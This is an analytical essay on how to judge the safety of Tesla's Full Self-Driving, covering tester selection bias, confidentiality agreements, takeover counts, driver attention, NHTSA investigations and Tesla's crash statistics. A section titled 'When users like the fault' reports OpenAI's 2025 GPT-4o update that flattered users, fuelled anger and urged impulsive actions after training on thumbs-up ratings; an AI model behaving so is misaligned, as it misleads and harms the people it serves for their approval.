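Owners told the interviewers that they avoided FSD in heavy traffic, in bad weather, on unfamiliar roads or when they were tired. One used it only where they would feel comfortable teaching a beginner to drive. Another had tested it at 6:30 on a Sunday morning because nobody was around. These choices are responsible, but they probably mean that testers encounter fewer pedestrians per mile with the beta than in ordinary driving. A low number of injured pedestrians is therefore weaker evidence of the beta's safety than it seems.

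A few testers instead went looking for mistakes. One spent evenings driving between addresses that an app picked at random from a couple of hundred in town. This is a very good way to find faults, but it cannot show how often an ordinary owner will encounter them.

Owners often took over without waiting for the car to make a mistake. One would not wait to see whether the car would turn safely through a gap in oncoming traffic. Another switched FSD off near a woman with a dog, expecting an embarrassing turn but probably not a collision. Some took over because they were in a hurry. Nordhoff and De Winter conclude that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary.

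This makes a fall in takeovers ambiguous. Suppose drivers take over 100 times to correct one version's dangerous mistakes and another 400 times out of caution. The next version makes 150 dangerous mistakes, but drivers trust it more and take over out of caution only 200 times. Takeovers fall 30%, from 500 to 350, while dangerous mistakes rise by half. This assumes that drivers catch every mistake. If trust also makes them less attentive, they will miss some, so takeovers will fall further and the software will look even better.

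### What testers report

Early testers had to accept a confidentiality agreement, whose wording Vice confirmed with several of them in September 2021. The agreement barred them from speaking to the media or giving journalists test rides, warned that many people wanted Tesla to fail, and encouraged them to share on social media "responsibly and selectively".

That month Galileo Russell, a YouTuber with access to the beta, filmed his car under the Seattle monorail. The car unexpectedly swerved right, towards people on a crossing, and Russell braked. A critic's clip of this spread widely on Twitter. Russell then deleted his video, explained that Tesla didn't want testers sharing everything, and said he would be more selective. Another tester, Rafael Santoni, left at least 90% of his testing unpublished, but only because publishing it would have been too much work. Most of the testers who declined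 to talk to Vice feared losing access to the beta, not a lawsuit.

NHTSA's order of 12 October 2021 required Tesla to provide copies of these agreements and to explain under oath how testers accepted them and whether ordinary Autopilot owners had to accept anything similar. Tesla had until 1 November to answer and faced penalties of up to $22,992 a day if it did not. NHTSA also objected to limits on what testers could post publicly, because public posts are one of the ways it learns about defects. In another letter, the agency asked how Tesla chose which customers to admit to the test, according to Claims Journal (2021).

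Tesla had already begun to drop the agreement. Jalopnik's *Tesla Does Away With The NDA On FSD Beta Footage* (2021) reports that Musk confirmed the change the day before the order, and that he had earlier said he wasn't sure why the agreement existed. The article argued that Tesla never needed it, because videos of FSD's failures were easy to find and Tesla had not had them removed from YouTube. This is a fair defence, and the wording that Vice published did not forbid complaints to NHTSA either. But we can't tell from these videos how many other failures testers kept to themselves, and fans who worry about embarrassing Tesla may keep quiet even without a contract.

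Owners' reports can also misrepresent which faults are most common, because owners report some faults less often than others. Suppose FSD brakes for no reason 100 times and passes too close to a cyclist 400 times. Owners report 80% of the braking, because it frightens them, but only 5% of the close passes, because they hardly notice them. Tesla then receives 80 reports of braking and 20 of close passes, so braking looks four times as common when it is a quarter as common. Tesla couldn't detect the error from the reports alone, since 20 reports could also come from 25 close passes if owners reported 80% of them. Rolling stops, which drew no field reports in 15 months, were probably a real example of such underreporting.

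Tesla may also have introduced bias when it chose which recordings to study. According to Electrek (2024), current and former employees told Business Insider that Tesla gave meticulous attention to data from Musk's cars and "VIP" treatment to data from well-known YouTubers. All but one of the employees were anonymous. If they are right, FSD may have improved most on the routes that appeared in popular videos, and viewers would have expected too much of it elsewhere. In September 2021, while Russell was praising version 10, a tester in Newport, Rhode Island, posted a video of an 18-minute drive with the same version in which she had to intervene several times a minute.

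### Who stays

In March 2024 Tesla began giving its North American owners a free month of FSD. The research firm YipitData tracked the card payments of nearly 3,500 of them and found that about 50 then bought or subscribed to it. Electrek's *Only 2% of Tesla Full Self-Driving trial users end up buying it* (2024) puts the share at about 2%, though the rounded figures give 1.4%.

Musk responded that the "take rate" was much higher than 2% but gave no number (Tesla North, 2024). He and YipitData could both be right, because they may have been describing different measures. A take rate normally means the share of all owners who have the feature, including those who bought it years earlier, while YipitData measured how many people paid after a free trial.

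Some people refused because of the price, since FSD still cost $8,000 or $99 a month after a cut. Electrek's writer was impressed by the new version but found driving with it on city streets more stressful than driving without it. Any later survey of subscribers would miss the people who left, whatever their reasons. If 45 of the 50 who paid told a researcher they loved FSD, satisfaction would be 90%, but those 45 would be little more than 1% of the people who had tried it.

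Several committed testers told Nordhoff and De Winter that they stopped using FSD after a bad update and tried again with the next one. One avoided particular stretches of road until the following version. So a poor version gets the fewest miles from the drivers and roads it works worst for, and its crash rate per mile may look better than it should.

### What the cars record, and what keen users notice

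Tesla doesn't have to rely on what testers choose to report, because it also collects footage and driving data from their cars. That helps more with some biases than with others:

| Source of bias | What automatic data can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Compare testers' driving with that of owners who don't have FSD | Differences that the car doesn't measure |
| Where and when they use it | Record the road, time and speed, so analysts can compare similar trips | The driver's reasons for avoiding a trip |
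| When they take over | Save the moments before and after | What the car would have done alone |
| What they report | Largely remove the need for reports | Faults the car doesn't recognise, and data that never reaches Tesla |
| Who stays | Show when an owner stops using FSD | How it would have driven for that owner afterwards |

Automatic data comes close to removing the reporting bias but not the others, and it still misses some crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a summary of its long investigation of Autopilot, explains that a crashed car can send data only if it has a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna. Tesla mostly received data from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar safety device, but only 18% of crashes reported to American police in 2021 set off an airbag. The agency found crashes with Autopilot engaged, some of them severe, that Tesla's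 cars had never reported to the company.

Cars also can't flag what their software doesn't detect. If FSD misjudges the distance to a cyclist and passes too closely, and the driver does nothing, the car may not save the video.

Keen users' reports are most valuable for their detail. One owner told Nordhoff and De Winter about stopping at a rural railway crossing with no gates, lights or bells, and switching FSD on while a train went through. The screen showed the train as a line of lorries, which then vanished, and the car began to accelerate towards the moving train. An ordinary owner might have reported only that the car moved off too early, but this one also described what the screen had shown, which could help an engineer find the cause. Friendly testers also mention some faults. One of the invited robotaxi riders in Austin remarked during a trip that the car was on the wrong side of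 the double yellow lines.

One good report is enough to prove that a dangerous fault exists, no matter how unusual the person who found it is. It's much harder to use such reports to prove that a fault is rare or that the software is safer than a person.

### When users like the fault

Enthusiasts can be relied on to find faults quickly only if they dislike those faults. In April 2025, OpenAI found that users may prefer a faulty version. Its update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

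Users' ratings had helped cause the problem. For this update, OpenAI began using thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses as an extra training signal, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

Before release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how groups respond to different versions. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no formal test for flattery, and it gave more weight to the users' response. The release began on 24 April. By Sunday the 27th OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it began restoring the old version the next day.

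Companies usually assign people to the groups in an A/B test at random, which should prevent bias from self-selection. OpenAI's test still missed the fault because it measured whether users were pleased. A test of rolling stops that measured owners' satisfaction would have the same problem, since an owner may enjoy a feature that a pedestrian dislikes. Similarly, if ChatGPT encourages someone to send an angry message, the person who receives it cannot rate ChatGPT's response.

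OpenAI has since promised to block a release over experts' concerns even when user tests look good, which addresses the mistake directly. It also planned an early testing stage that users could join to give feedback. Their written comments may be more useful than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but these testers will also be volunteers, and they may like flattery as much as the previous group did.

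### Fairer tests

A maker could remove much of the bias by inviting people at random. Tesla could have drawn lots among all owners with suitable cars, invited the winners to use FSD, and compared their crashes with those of the other owners over all driving, with FSD on or off. The invited group would have to include people who declined FSD or later stopped using it. On average, the two groups would be equally careful and alike in other traits, including unmeasured ones. Counting all miles would also prevent testers from making FSD look safer by using it only on easy roads. If the crash counts came from police and insurance records, they wouldn't depend on what testers chose to report.

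Suppose the uninvited group crashes 1.25 times per million miles and the invited group 1.15 times, and 40% of the invited owners use FSD. The average difference of 0.10 comes from that 40%, so the effect on those who use it is:

0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25 fewer crashes per million miles

This holds only if the invitation doesn't change how people drive. Requiring owners to earn a score first would break that condition, unless both groups had to earn it. The result would also describe the driver and the software together, so it could not show what the software would do alone.

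Such a trial would have been large but possible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.25 to 1.00 crashes per million miles, with the usual 95% confidence, each group must drive about:

7.84 × (1.25 + 1.00) / (1.25 − 1.00)² ≈ 282 million miles

The 7.84 comes from the chosen confidence level and chance of detection. If each owner drove 12,000 miles a year, about 23,500 owners per group would drive this distance in a year. If only half of those invited used FSD, the average difference would halve and each group would need about 100,000 owners. The beta was big enough for that by early 2023. But serious injuries to pedestrians are far rarer than crashes, so even this trial could provide little evidence about them.

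A good objection to drawing lots among everyone is that it would give unfinished software to less careful drivers. The Safety Score made the evidence worse, but it may have protected people on the road. A reasonable compromise is to set a minimum standard of driving and draw lots among applicants who meet it. The results would then apply only to drivers who meet that standard, and the maker would need further evidence before opening the beta to everybody, as Tesla did in November 2022.

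A staged rollout can provide a comparison group with little extra work, because some applicants have to wait anyway. Tesla came close to this by accident in October 2021, when owners with a score of 100 got the beta a few weeks before those with 99. The two groups must have been fairly similar, apart from any owners who had cheated their way to 100. But 1,000 owners together drive only about a million miles a month, and a careful group that size would have about one crash every two months, too few for a useful comparison. Tesla could have learned much more by randomly choosing who went first in the far larger groups it admitted later.

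Outsiders would still need to check the results. American rules require carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. In a letter to Tesla that October, NHTSA (2025) said it had opened an audit of the company's compliance after identifying numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes. To calculate a crash rate, independent researchers would also need the miles driven with and without FSD, sorted by software version and type of road, including miles driven by owners who had stopped using it. If regulators tested their own cars too, Tesla should ideally not know which cars those were, given what its employees said about special treatment for famous drivers.

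## Whether ordinary owners can supervise unfinished software

The danger to a cyclist beside the car depends largely on whether owners catch FSD's dangerous mistakes. If owners often miss them, the cyclist depends on the software alone, and the owner is there mainly to take the blame. Crash totals reflect the driver and the software together, so it is more useful to ask how much time an owner has to act and how drivers use that time.

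### The seconds available

Suppose a car on FSD approaches a stationary vehicle in its lane. Software that was working properly would brake gently, at about 3 metres per second squared, so it would start 30 metres away at 30 mph and 120 metres away at 60 mph. Until then, the owner can't tell from the car's movement whether the software has detected the obstacle. After that, the owner has to notice that the car isn't slowing, decide that it isn't going to, and brake hard. Hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, stops the car in 13 metres from 30 mph and in 51 metres from 60 mph. The time left for noticing, deciding and moving a foot to the pedal is:

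30 mph: (30 − 13) / 13.4 metres per second ≈ 1.3 seconds

60 mph: (120 − 51) / 26.8 metres per second ≈ 2.6 seconds

| Owner starts braking after | At 30 mph | At 60 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | Hits at about 14 mph | Stops in time |
| 2 seconds | Hits at about 26 mph | Stops in time |
| 3 seconds | Hits at 30 mph, before braking | Hits at about 29 mph |

An alert driver needs roughly 1.5 seconds to react to something unexpected. The slower street in this example is therefore harder to supervise, because the software can properly wait longer before braking there, which leaves the owner less time to react. Most of the pedestrians are there too. Software that slowed down earlier would give the owner more time. An owner can also brake without waiting to see what the car will do, as some of the testers Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed did, but then gets less use out of the feature.

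Steering errors can leave even less time. If FSD steers into the oncoming lane when another car is 40 metres away and both are travelling at 30 mph, they meet in 1.5 seconds.

A Level 2 car may give no warning of any of this. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) deals with "silent failures", in which the software misreads the road and so doesn't alert the driver. It cites an experiment in which lane-keeping failed silently, and drivers who were busy with something else responded more slowly and strayed out of their lane more. Much of the other research measures an easier task, in which the car tells the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of that research, counts takeover time from the car's request. Even with such a request, drivers in one set of non-urgent tests took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

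In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) cite that range from earlier work. They collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, and their results are partly reassuring. Drivers who braked or steered usually began before the system switched off, so they were acting on their own judgement.

But the danger often grew for a moment after the driver took over. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lowest in the five seconds after the switch-off rather than the five before. When drivers braked, it reached its lowest value an average of about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The drivers had many makes of car, but all had equipment running openpilot, an open-source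 driver-assistance program, so they were probably keener on the technology than most owners.

### Attention as the software improves

If the software makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles, an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year has to deal with about ten a month. If it makes one every 100,000 miles, the same owner will encounter one about every eight years and has little reason to expect it on any given drive.

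This can make better software more dangerous for a while. The figures below are invented, but the pattern doesn't need extreme assumptions:

| Software makes a dangerous mistake every | Owner misses | A mistake gets past both every |
|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 1% | 10,000 miles |
| 1,000 miles | 20% | 5,000 miles |
| 100,000 miles | 80% | 125,000 miles |

The second version is ten times better than the first, but twice as dangerous once its owner's supervision is taken into account. The third is much safer than either, even though its owner hardly supervises it. Public evidence doesn't show which row today's FSD is closest to. According to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026), one Tesla owner who sleeps while the system drives told NBC News, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away."

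Studies that film ordinary drivers over several weeks find a similar drift. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, describes two such studies that IIHS ran with MIT. In the first, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo with a Level 2 system for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves and used their phones more with the system on than without it. Three groups of volunteers used different versions of the software. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third, which had the newest software, was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

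The second study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), followed 14 people who had never used Tesla's Autopilot. Each began with 90 minutes of training, more than most buyers get. At that time the car measured attention only by whether the driver turned the steering wheel slightly. If the driver didn't, the car flashed a reminder, then sounded alarms, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

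In just over 12,000 miles, the drivers set off 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. From the first week to the fourth, initial reminders per mile rose by 26%, while escalations to louder warnings fell by 64%. Drivers were learning how long they could ignore the road before they had to nudge the wheel. They also spent more of the time around each reminder looking away or doing something else. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so a small number of people may cause much of the worst misuse.

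Fourteen people are too few to show how common any of this is. But Mueller and colleagues also draw a hopeful conclusion. The drivers adapted their behaviour to the system, so they might be more attentive if the system required it.

In a driving simulator, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) found that people glanced at the speedometer and central mirror less often while the automation was driving. Ignoring the speedometer is reasonable if the car controls its own speed, but a driver who hasn't checked the mirror has to do so, or guess what is behind, before braking hard.

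### What the Autopilot investigation found

The largest body of evidence on real crashes comes from NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, which began in 2021 and closed in April 2024. The agency reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. It set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient evidence or another driver being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, obstacle or person in its path. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people.

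For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. A car at 60 mph travels 134 metres in five seconds. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes hard needs about 92 metres to stop, so most of these crashes were probably avoidable. The agency also had data on what drivers did before 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact, and in 78% the driver either didn't steer or steered that late.

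Some of the victims were outside the car. In March 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed on Autopilot hit a child who was getting off a school bus in North Carolina. The child survived with serious injuries. NHTSA concluded that both the bus and the child would have been visible to an attentive driver.

Drivers who crashed while using Tesla's Autopilot had mostly satisfied the car's attention checks beforehand. In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA blamed a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Tesla recalled the cars to strengthen the warnings.

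NHTSA also criticised how Autopilot responded to manual steering. If the driver tried to correct the car's course, Autosteer resisted and then switched off, whereas rival systems let the driver steer and then resumed. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) found that drivers accustomed to systems that switch off in this way were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in tricky situations. Small corrections are a large part of supervising a car, so a design should not discourage them.

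These figures cover only crashes. If an owner brakes in time, NHTSA has nothing to review, so the 82% doesn't measure what share of Autopilot's mistakes owners miss. People driving unaided also run into things they should have seen, often without braking. But the investigation does show that many owners failed at an easy version of the task, with a visible hazard and plenty of time to react.

### How far this applies to FSD

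The Autopilot results do not measure FSD. NHTSA counted 75 crashes involving the FSD beta separately from the 467. FSD also detects and responds to more than Autopilot did, and Tesla now monitors drivers with a camera. But FSD drives through junctions, where a mistake can begin much closer to other people.

Later investigations suggest that supervision of FSD can fail in a different way. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (October 2025) listed 58 reported incidents, including cars that entered junctions against a red light or changed lanes into oncoming traffic. Some of the lane changes apparently gave the driver little notice or chance to intervene. In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car first stopped completely. An owner who sees the car stop will reasonably assume that the software has recognised the light, and may relax just before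 the car pulls out.

Better monitoring can help only drivers who had time to react and didn't use it, as was the case for many Autopilot drivers. Some of these FSD drivers may have been watching and still not had time to react.

Owners also have trouble supervising FSD in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine incidents, one of them fatal, involving conditions such as glare or airborne dust. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD failed to detect that its cameras were impaired, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. An owner who sees fog still can't tell how badly it affects the cameras. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026), NHTSA told Tesla that the drivers may not have known that FSD was struggling or that they were responsible for stepping in. The investigation is still open, and nine incidents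 are a tiny number for a fleet of this size, but they show that an owner can't reliably supervise a failure that the car doesn't reveal in time.

### Trained test drivers and owners

SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), usually called J3018, gives companies that test prototype Level 3 to 5 vehicles guidance on training the test drivers who sit in the car and take over when necessary. Gardner Web summarises its main recommendations, and the industry group AVSC has its own best practice for choosing, training and re-evaluating these drivers.

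| | Professional test driver | American FSD owner |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The company chooses drivers | Anyone who pays, since November 2022 |
| Training | Classroom, simulator, closed track, then public roads; evasive driving for early prototypes | Warnings and a manual |
| Time at the wheel | Guidelines on how long to work between breaks | The owner decides |
| Second person | Recommended, to handle other tasks and help keep the driver attentive | None required |
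| Later checks | Periodic re-evaluation | Automatic monitoring while driving |

FSD users interviewed for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) described getting very little formal instruction. One learned partly by watching other drivers on YouTube, and another by watching her husband, who had used FSD since version 10. Several assumed they needed no preparation because they could switch it on at once. According to Popa, drivers in the Netherlands must now pass a tutorial and a quiz before using FSD.

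SAE International's testing guide, J3018, doesn't apply to Tesla's FSD. The earlier edition, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of SAE Level 3, 4, and 5* (2019), excludes Levels 1 and 2 because those features rely on a driver's constant supervision. The guide would recommend two people in the car if Tesla called the same software a Level 4 prototype and tested it with employees, but because Tesla calls it Level 2, an untrained owner can supervise it alone.

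Tesla can fairly say that its staff try each version before customers get it, so owners aren't driving the earliest prototypes. It couldn't put a second person in every customer's car, but a short course and a limit on continuous use would cost little and require no new technology.

### From the steering wheel to the cabin camera

A sensor in the steering wheel can detect a hand but not what the driver is looking at. About half of the reminders in the IIHS study went to people who already had a hand on the wheel, while a driver reading a phone could satisfy the sensor by nudging the wheel. A camera facing the driver tracks the eyes and head, which gives a much closer measure of attention.

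IIHS first rated the safeguards on Level 2 systems in March 2024 and gave the Tesla Model 3 a "poor". IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* gave the same rating to cars from Ford, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo, so weak safeguards were not unique to Tesla. The rating is also old, and Tesla has changed its software many times since.

Some of those changes required less of the driver. In August 2025 Tesla publicly promised an update that would "reduce the need for driver attention" and bring fewer "nags", as owners call the reminders. Around the same time, cars began to show messages such as "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD" (quoted from WIRED in *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel*, Office of Raja Krishnamoorthi, 2026). Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Tesla how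 it could reconcile this with a manual that requires an attentive driver at all times. A sleepy driver may well be safer with FSD for the next minute, but may then drive on for another hour when the message should have been to stop.

Musk told shareholders in November that Tesla would let drivers text while using Full Self-Driving (FSD), according to Electrek's *Elon Musk claims Tesla FSD drivers can now text and drive*. On 4 December, an owner asked on X whether version 14.2.1 allowed it, and Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes."

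The software matched his description. In Teslarati's *We tested Tesla Full Self-Driving’s ability to let you text and drive* (2025), published the same day, the tester could use a phone in light traffic without reminders but got alerts to watch the road in heavy traffic. Tesla had relaxed enforcement of a rule it kept in the manual. EVXL's *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD Allows Texting While Driving Despite 49-State Ban* (2025) notes that FSD was still a Level 2 system and that the driver, not Tesla, was liable.

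Musk argues, according to BBC's *Is texting behind the wheel of a self-driving Tesla crazy?*, that people text anyway and are safer doing it with FSD. That could be true. Suppose attentive owners crash equally often with or without FSD, and texting makes a crash four times as likely without FSD but only twice as likely with it. If 20 in every 100 owners text either way, FSD cuts the group's crashes by a quarter. But if the update's looser reminders lead 60 in every 100 to text, the gain disappears. Tesla could use its cameras to count how many owners started using their phones after the update, which would largely settle whether Musk is right.

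Popa reports that some owners get past the camera monitoring with sunglasses, dolls' heads or photographs of themselves in front of the lens. NBC News found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026. People post what is striking, so the videos can't show how common this is. In September 2026 Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois congressman, asked NHTSA whether it had tested the camera with sunglasses or an obstructed lens.

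### The case for trusting owners

Tesla's defenders can point out that the camera catches much that the steering sensor missed, and that drivers can now be penalized for misuse. Five attention violations can lead to a suspension from FSD, according to EVXL. The IIHS study suggests that penalties work to some extent, because lockouts became rarer as drivers learned to avoid them. For a commuter who depends on the feature, a suspension is probably a stronger deterrent than any warning screen, but it won't deter someone who has always been able to fool the camera with a photograph.

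The other defence is the record of more than 10 billion supervised miles. Those miles show that the software and its drivers together usually avoid crashes, since people would have noticed if the fleet crashed every few hundred miles. They don't show how much the owners contribute. Suppose FSD alone would have a serious crash every million miles and owners prevent 90% of them. The record would show one serious crash every 10 million miles, the same as if FSD alone would have one every 5 million miles and owners prevented half.

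The two cases are the same for a pedestrian today, but they diverge when the maker relaxes the reminders. If owners stopped paying attention altogether, crashes would rise tenfold in the first case but only double in the second. Tesla could use its recordings to estimate which case is closer to the truth, for example by replaying the moments before takeovers in simulation and checking where the driver was looking. Without such results, outsiders can't tell whether the looser reminders of late 2025 were a reasonable response to better software or a serious gamble.

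The answer also depends on who is supervising. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that Tesla has promoted FSD with videos of a 93-year-old and an 87-year-old. In the second, it promised that FSD "can give you back your freedom". Two personal injury lawyers told her that people who need the car to drive because their sight or reactions are failing make poor backups for it. The lawyers stand to gain from lawsuits over FSD, but their point is sound. A University of Iowa study she cites found that drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than middle-aged drivers to be at fault in crashes at traffic signals. NHTSA is also investigating how FSD performs at signals.

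Whether FSD makes an older driver's trips safer depends largely on what she would do without it. If she would drive herself, FSD may well make her safer, even if she catches only some of its mistakes. If she had given up driving and FSD puts her back on the road, the people around her face a new risk, and she is less able than most owners to protect them from it.

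## How much danger falls on people outside the car

A count of the people hit by cars on FSD can't show how much danger FSD adds to ordinary driving. For that, we need a difference:

extra harm = people outside the car injured per million miles with FSD − people outside the car injured per million miles without it

The danger that Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) adds for bystanders is the rate at which cars harm them with FSD on, minus the rate with it off. Both rates have to cover the same drivers on the same roads. If the result is negative, FSD makes the street safer for bystanders. Neither Tesla nor NHTSA has published this figure.

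An overall crash rate is a poor measure of the danger to people outside the car. In a hypothetical example, a billion miles without the system produce 80 crashes that injure only people in the car and 20 that injure someone outside it. With the system, the numbers are 30 and 25. Total crashes fall by 45%, but crashes that injure bystanders rise by 25%. Something like this could happen if the software were very good at staying in lane but poor at detecting people on crossings.

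Official counts often combine people inside the car with people outside it. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reports that NHTSA had opened 46 special investigations of Tesla crashes involving driver assistance in a decade. More than a dozen of those crashes were fatal, but that total combines drivers, passengers and pedestrians.

### What Tesla counts as a collision

Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators, divides collisions into major and minor. A major collision sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. A minor one sets off no such restraint but changes the car's speed by at least 8 kilometres an hour within 150 milliseconds.

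A pedestrian is usually too light to do either. If a car weighing 1,900 kilograms hits a 75-kilogram person at 50 kilometres an hour and carries them along, the car slows by only:

50 × 75 / (1,900 + 75) ≈ 1.9 kilometres an hour

By the same calculation, the car would have to be travelling at about 210 kilometres an hour to slow by 8 kilometres an hour. A crash that kills a pedestrian may therefore count as neither major nor minor. Tesla acknowledges on its website that federal records of fatal crashes include "difficult-to-detect incidents involving certain object types", a description that would fit pedestrians. Tesla's figures are more informative about people in other vehicles, who are also bystanders, because a crash between two cars is much more likely to meet one of the definitions.

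Tesla has some evidence about pedestrians and cyclists. In more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities, FSD passed 99.7% of the tests at pedestrian crossings and 99.9% of those that required it to yield to cyclists, and Tesla recorded no safety-critical events. These results are encouraging, but Tesla chose the routes and decided what counted as a pass, and the tests can't show how often customers' cars hit people.

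### How Tesla compares FSD with the average driver

Tesla's claims about FSD's safety have changed several times. In July 2025, its finance chief said FSD was ten times safer than a human driver. That November, Tesla published a new safety report with a figure of about seven times. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical newsletter article, gives the latest claim as nine times fewer major collisions.

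The February 2026 figures show how large the record had become. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, Tesla counted 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion North American miles with FSD, or one every 5.3 million miles. To compare such figures with ordinary driving, Tesla estimates an American average in four steps:

1. It takes the total miles that all American vehicles travel in a year from federal highway statistics.
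2. It divides those miles by the estimated number of vehicles involved in crashes after which a tow truck removed at least one passenger vehicle.
3. It splits the result between highways and other roads in the same proportions as collisions in Teslas that people drive manually, because the federal data have no comparable split.
4. It estimates minor collisions from the ratio of minor to major ones in those same Teslas.

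Only the first two steps use national crash and mileage data. Tesla's "U.S. average" for city streets is therefore a national total adjusted to match the pattern of crashes in Teslas.

For an examination published in May 2026, Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review this method. Ten called the statistics misleading marketing rather than a serious investigation.

The largest measured error came from comparing different kinds of crashes. Tesla counted crashes in its own cars that set off an airbag, but its national figure counted every crash that needed a tow truck, including milder ones. If a third of towed crashes set off an airbag, two equally safe fleets would seem to differ by a factor of three.

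Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, did a comparison for Reuters that counted only crashes in which airbags went off, both for Teslas and for the average vehicle. Teslas on FSD or Autopilot went about three times as far between these crashes as the average vehicle, not ten times as Tesla had claimed. Two other researchers checked the calculation. Tesla could have made the same comparison, since the federal data identify crashes in which airbags went off. If the same correction applies to Tesla's later claim of seven times, that figure falls to a little over two.

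Tesla's cars are also much newer, averaging 4.1 years old against 12.8 for all American vehicles, and newer cars from most makers have automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring. Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who criticised Tesla's use of untrained testers, compared Tesla's claim to boasting that a jet is faster than a World War II bomber.

Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Tesla's November 2025 report gave 8.9 million highway miles per major collision with FSD, 5 million for manually driven Teslas with modern safety features, and 1.5 million for the American average. FSD looks 5.9 times better than the average but only 1.8 times better than the manually driven Teslas.

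Koopman also noticed that, on other roads, Teslas built before the company added active safety features went 776,000 miles between major collisions, compared with 505,000 nationally. These cars had neither FSD nor automatic braking, yet they looked about 1.5 times better than average. Their owners may have been better drivers or used safer roads, or Tesla may have missed some crashes. Whatever the reason, FSD should not get credit for that part of the difference.

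Drivers' ages could also make FSD look safer than it is, as careful owners did for the useless software in the earlier example. If young drivers crash three times as often as other drivers and drive 12% of all miles but only 5% of FSD miles, FSD would look 11% safer without preventing any crashes. Koopman thinks FSD owners may well be more mature drivers, but Tesla has not published the ages needed to correct for this.

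Tesla didn't answer detailed questions from Reuters. On its website, it defends the national figure as a rough estimate from the best available sources and accepts that its assumptions could bias the figure in either direction. For example, it points out that people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, which makes the average driver look safer than they are. Tesla's main defence is that FSD has a "clear and undeniable" advantage over manually driven Teslas, which it considers the most direct comparison.

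Comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas is a good reply to the complaint about old cars. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), an academic review, also suggests this comparison. It treats Tesla's statistics as useful early signals that still need fair comparisons between drivers and driving conditions.

### FSD and manually driven Teslas on the same kinds of road

The dashboard for regulators gives enough detail to check part of Tesla's defence. It covers North American driving from January to October 2025:

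| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Other main roads | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Busy urban streets | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local streets | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |

Over all roads together, FSD had 0.20 major collisions per million miles and manual driving had 0.51, so FSD seems to cut them by 61%. But owners used FSD more on highways, where collisions are rarer. If manual drivers had driven FSD's mix of roads, their rate would have been:

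(0.631 × 0.213) + (0.105 × 0.459) + (0.221 × 0.760) + (0.043 × 0.999) ≈ 0.39

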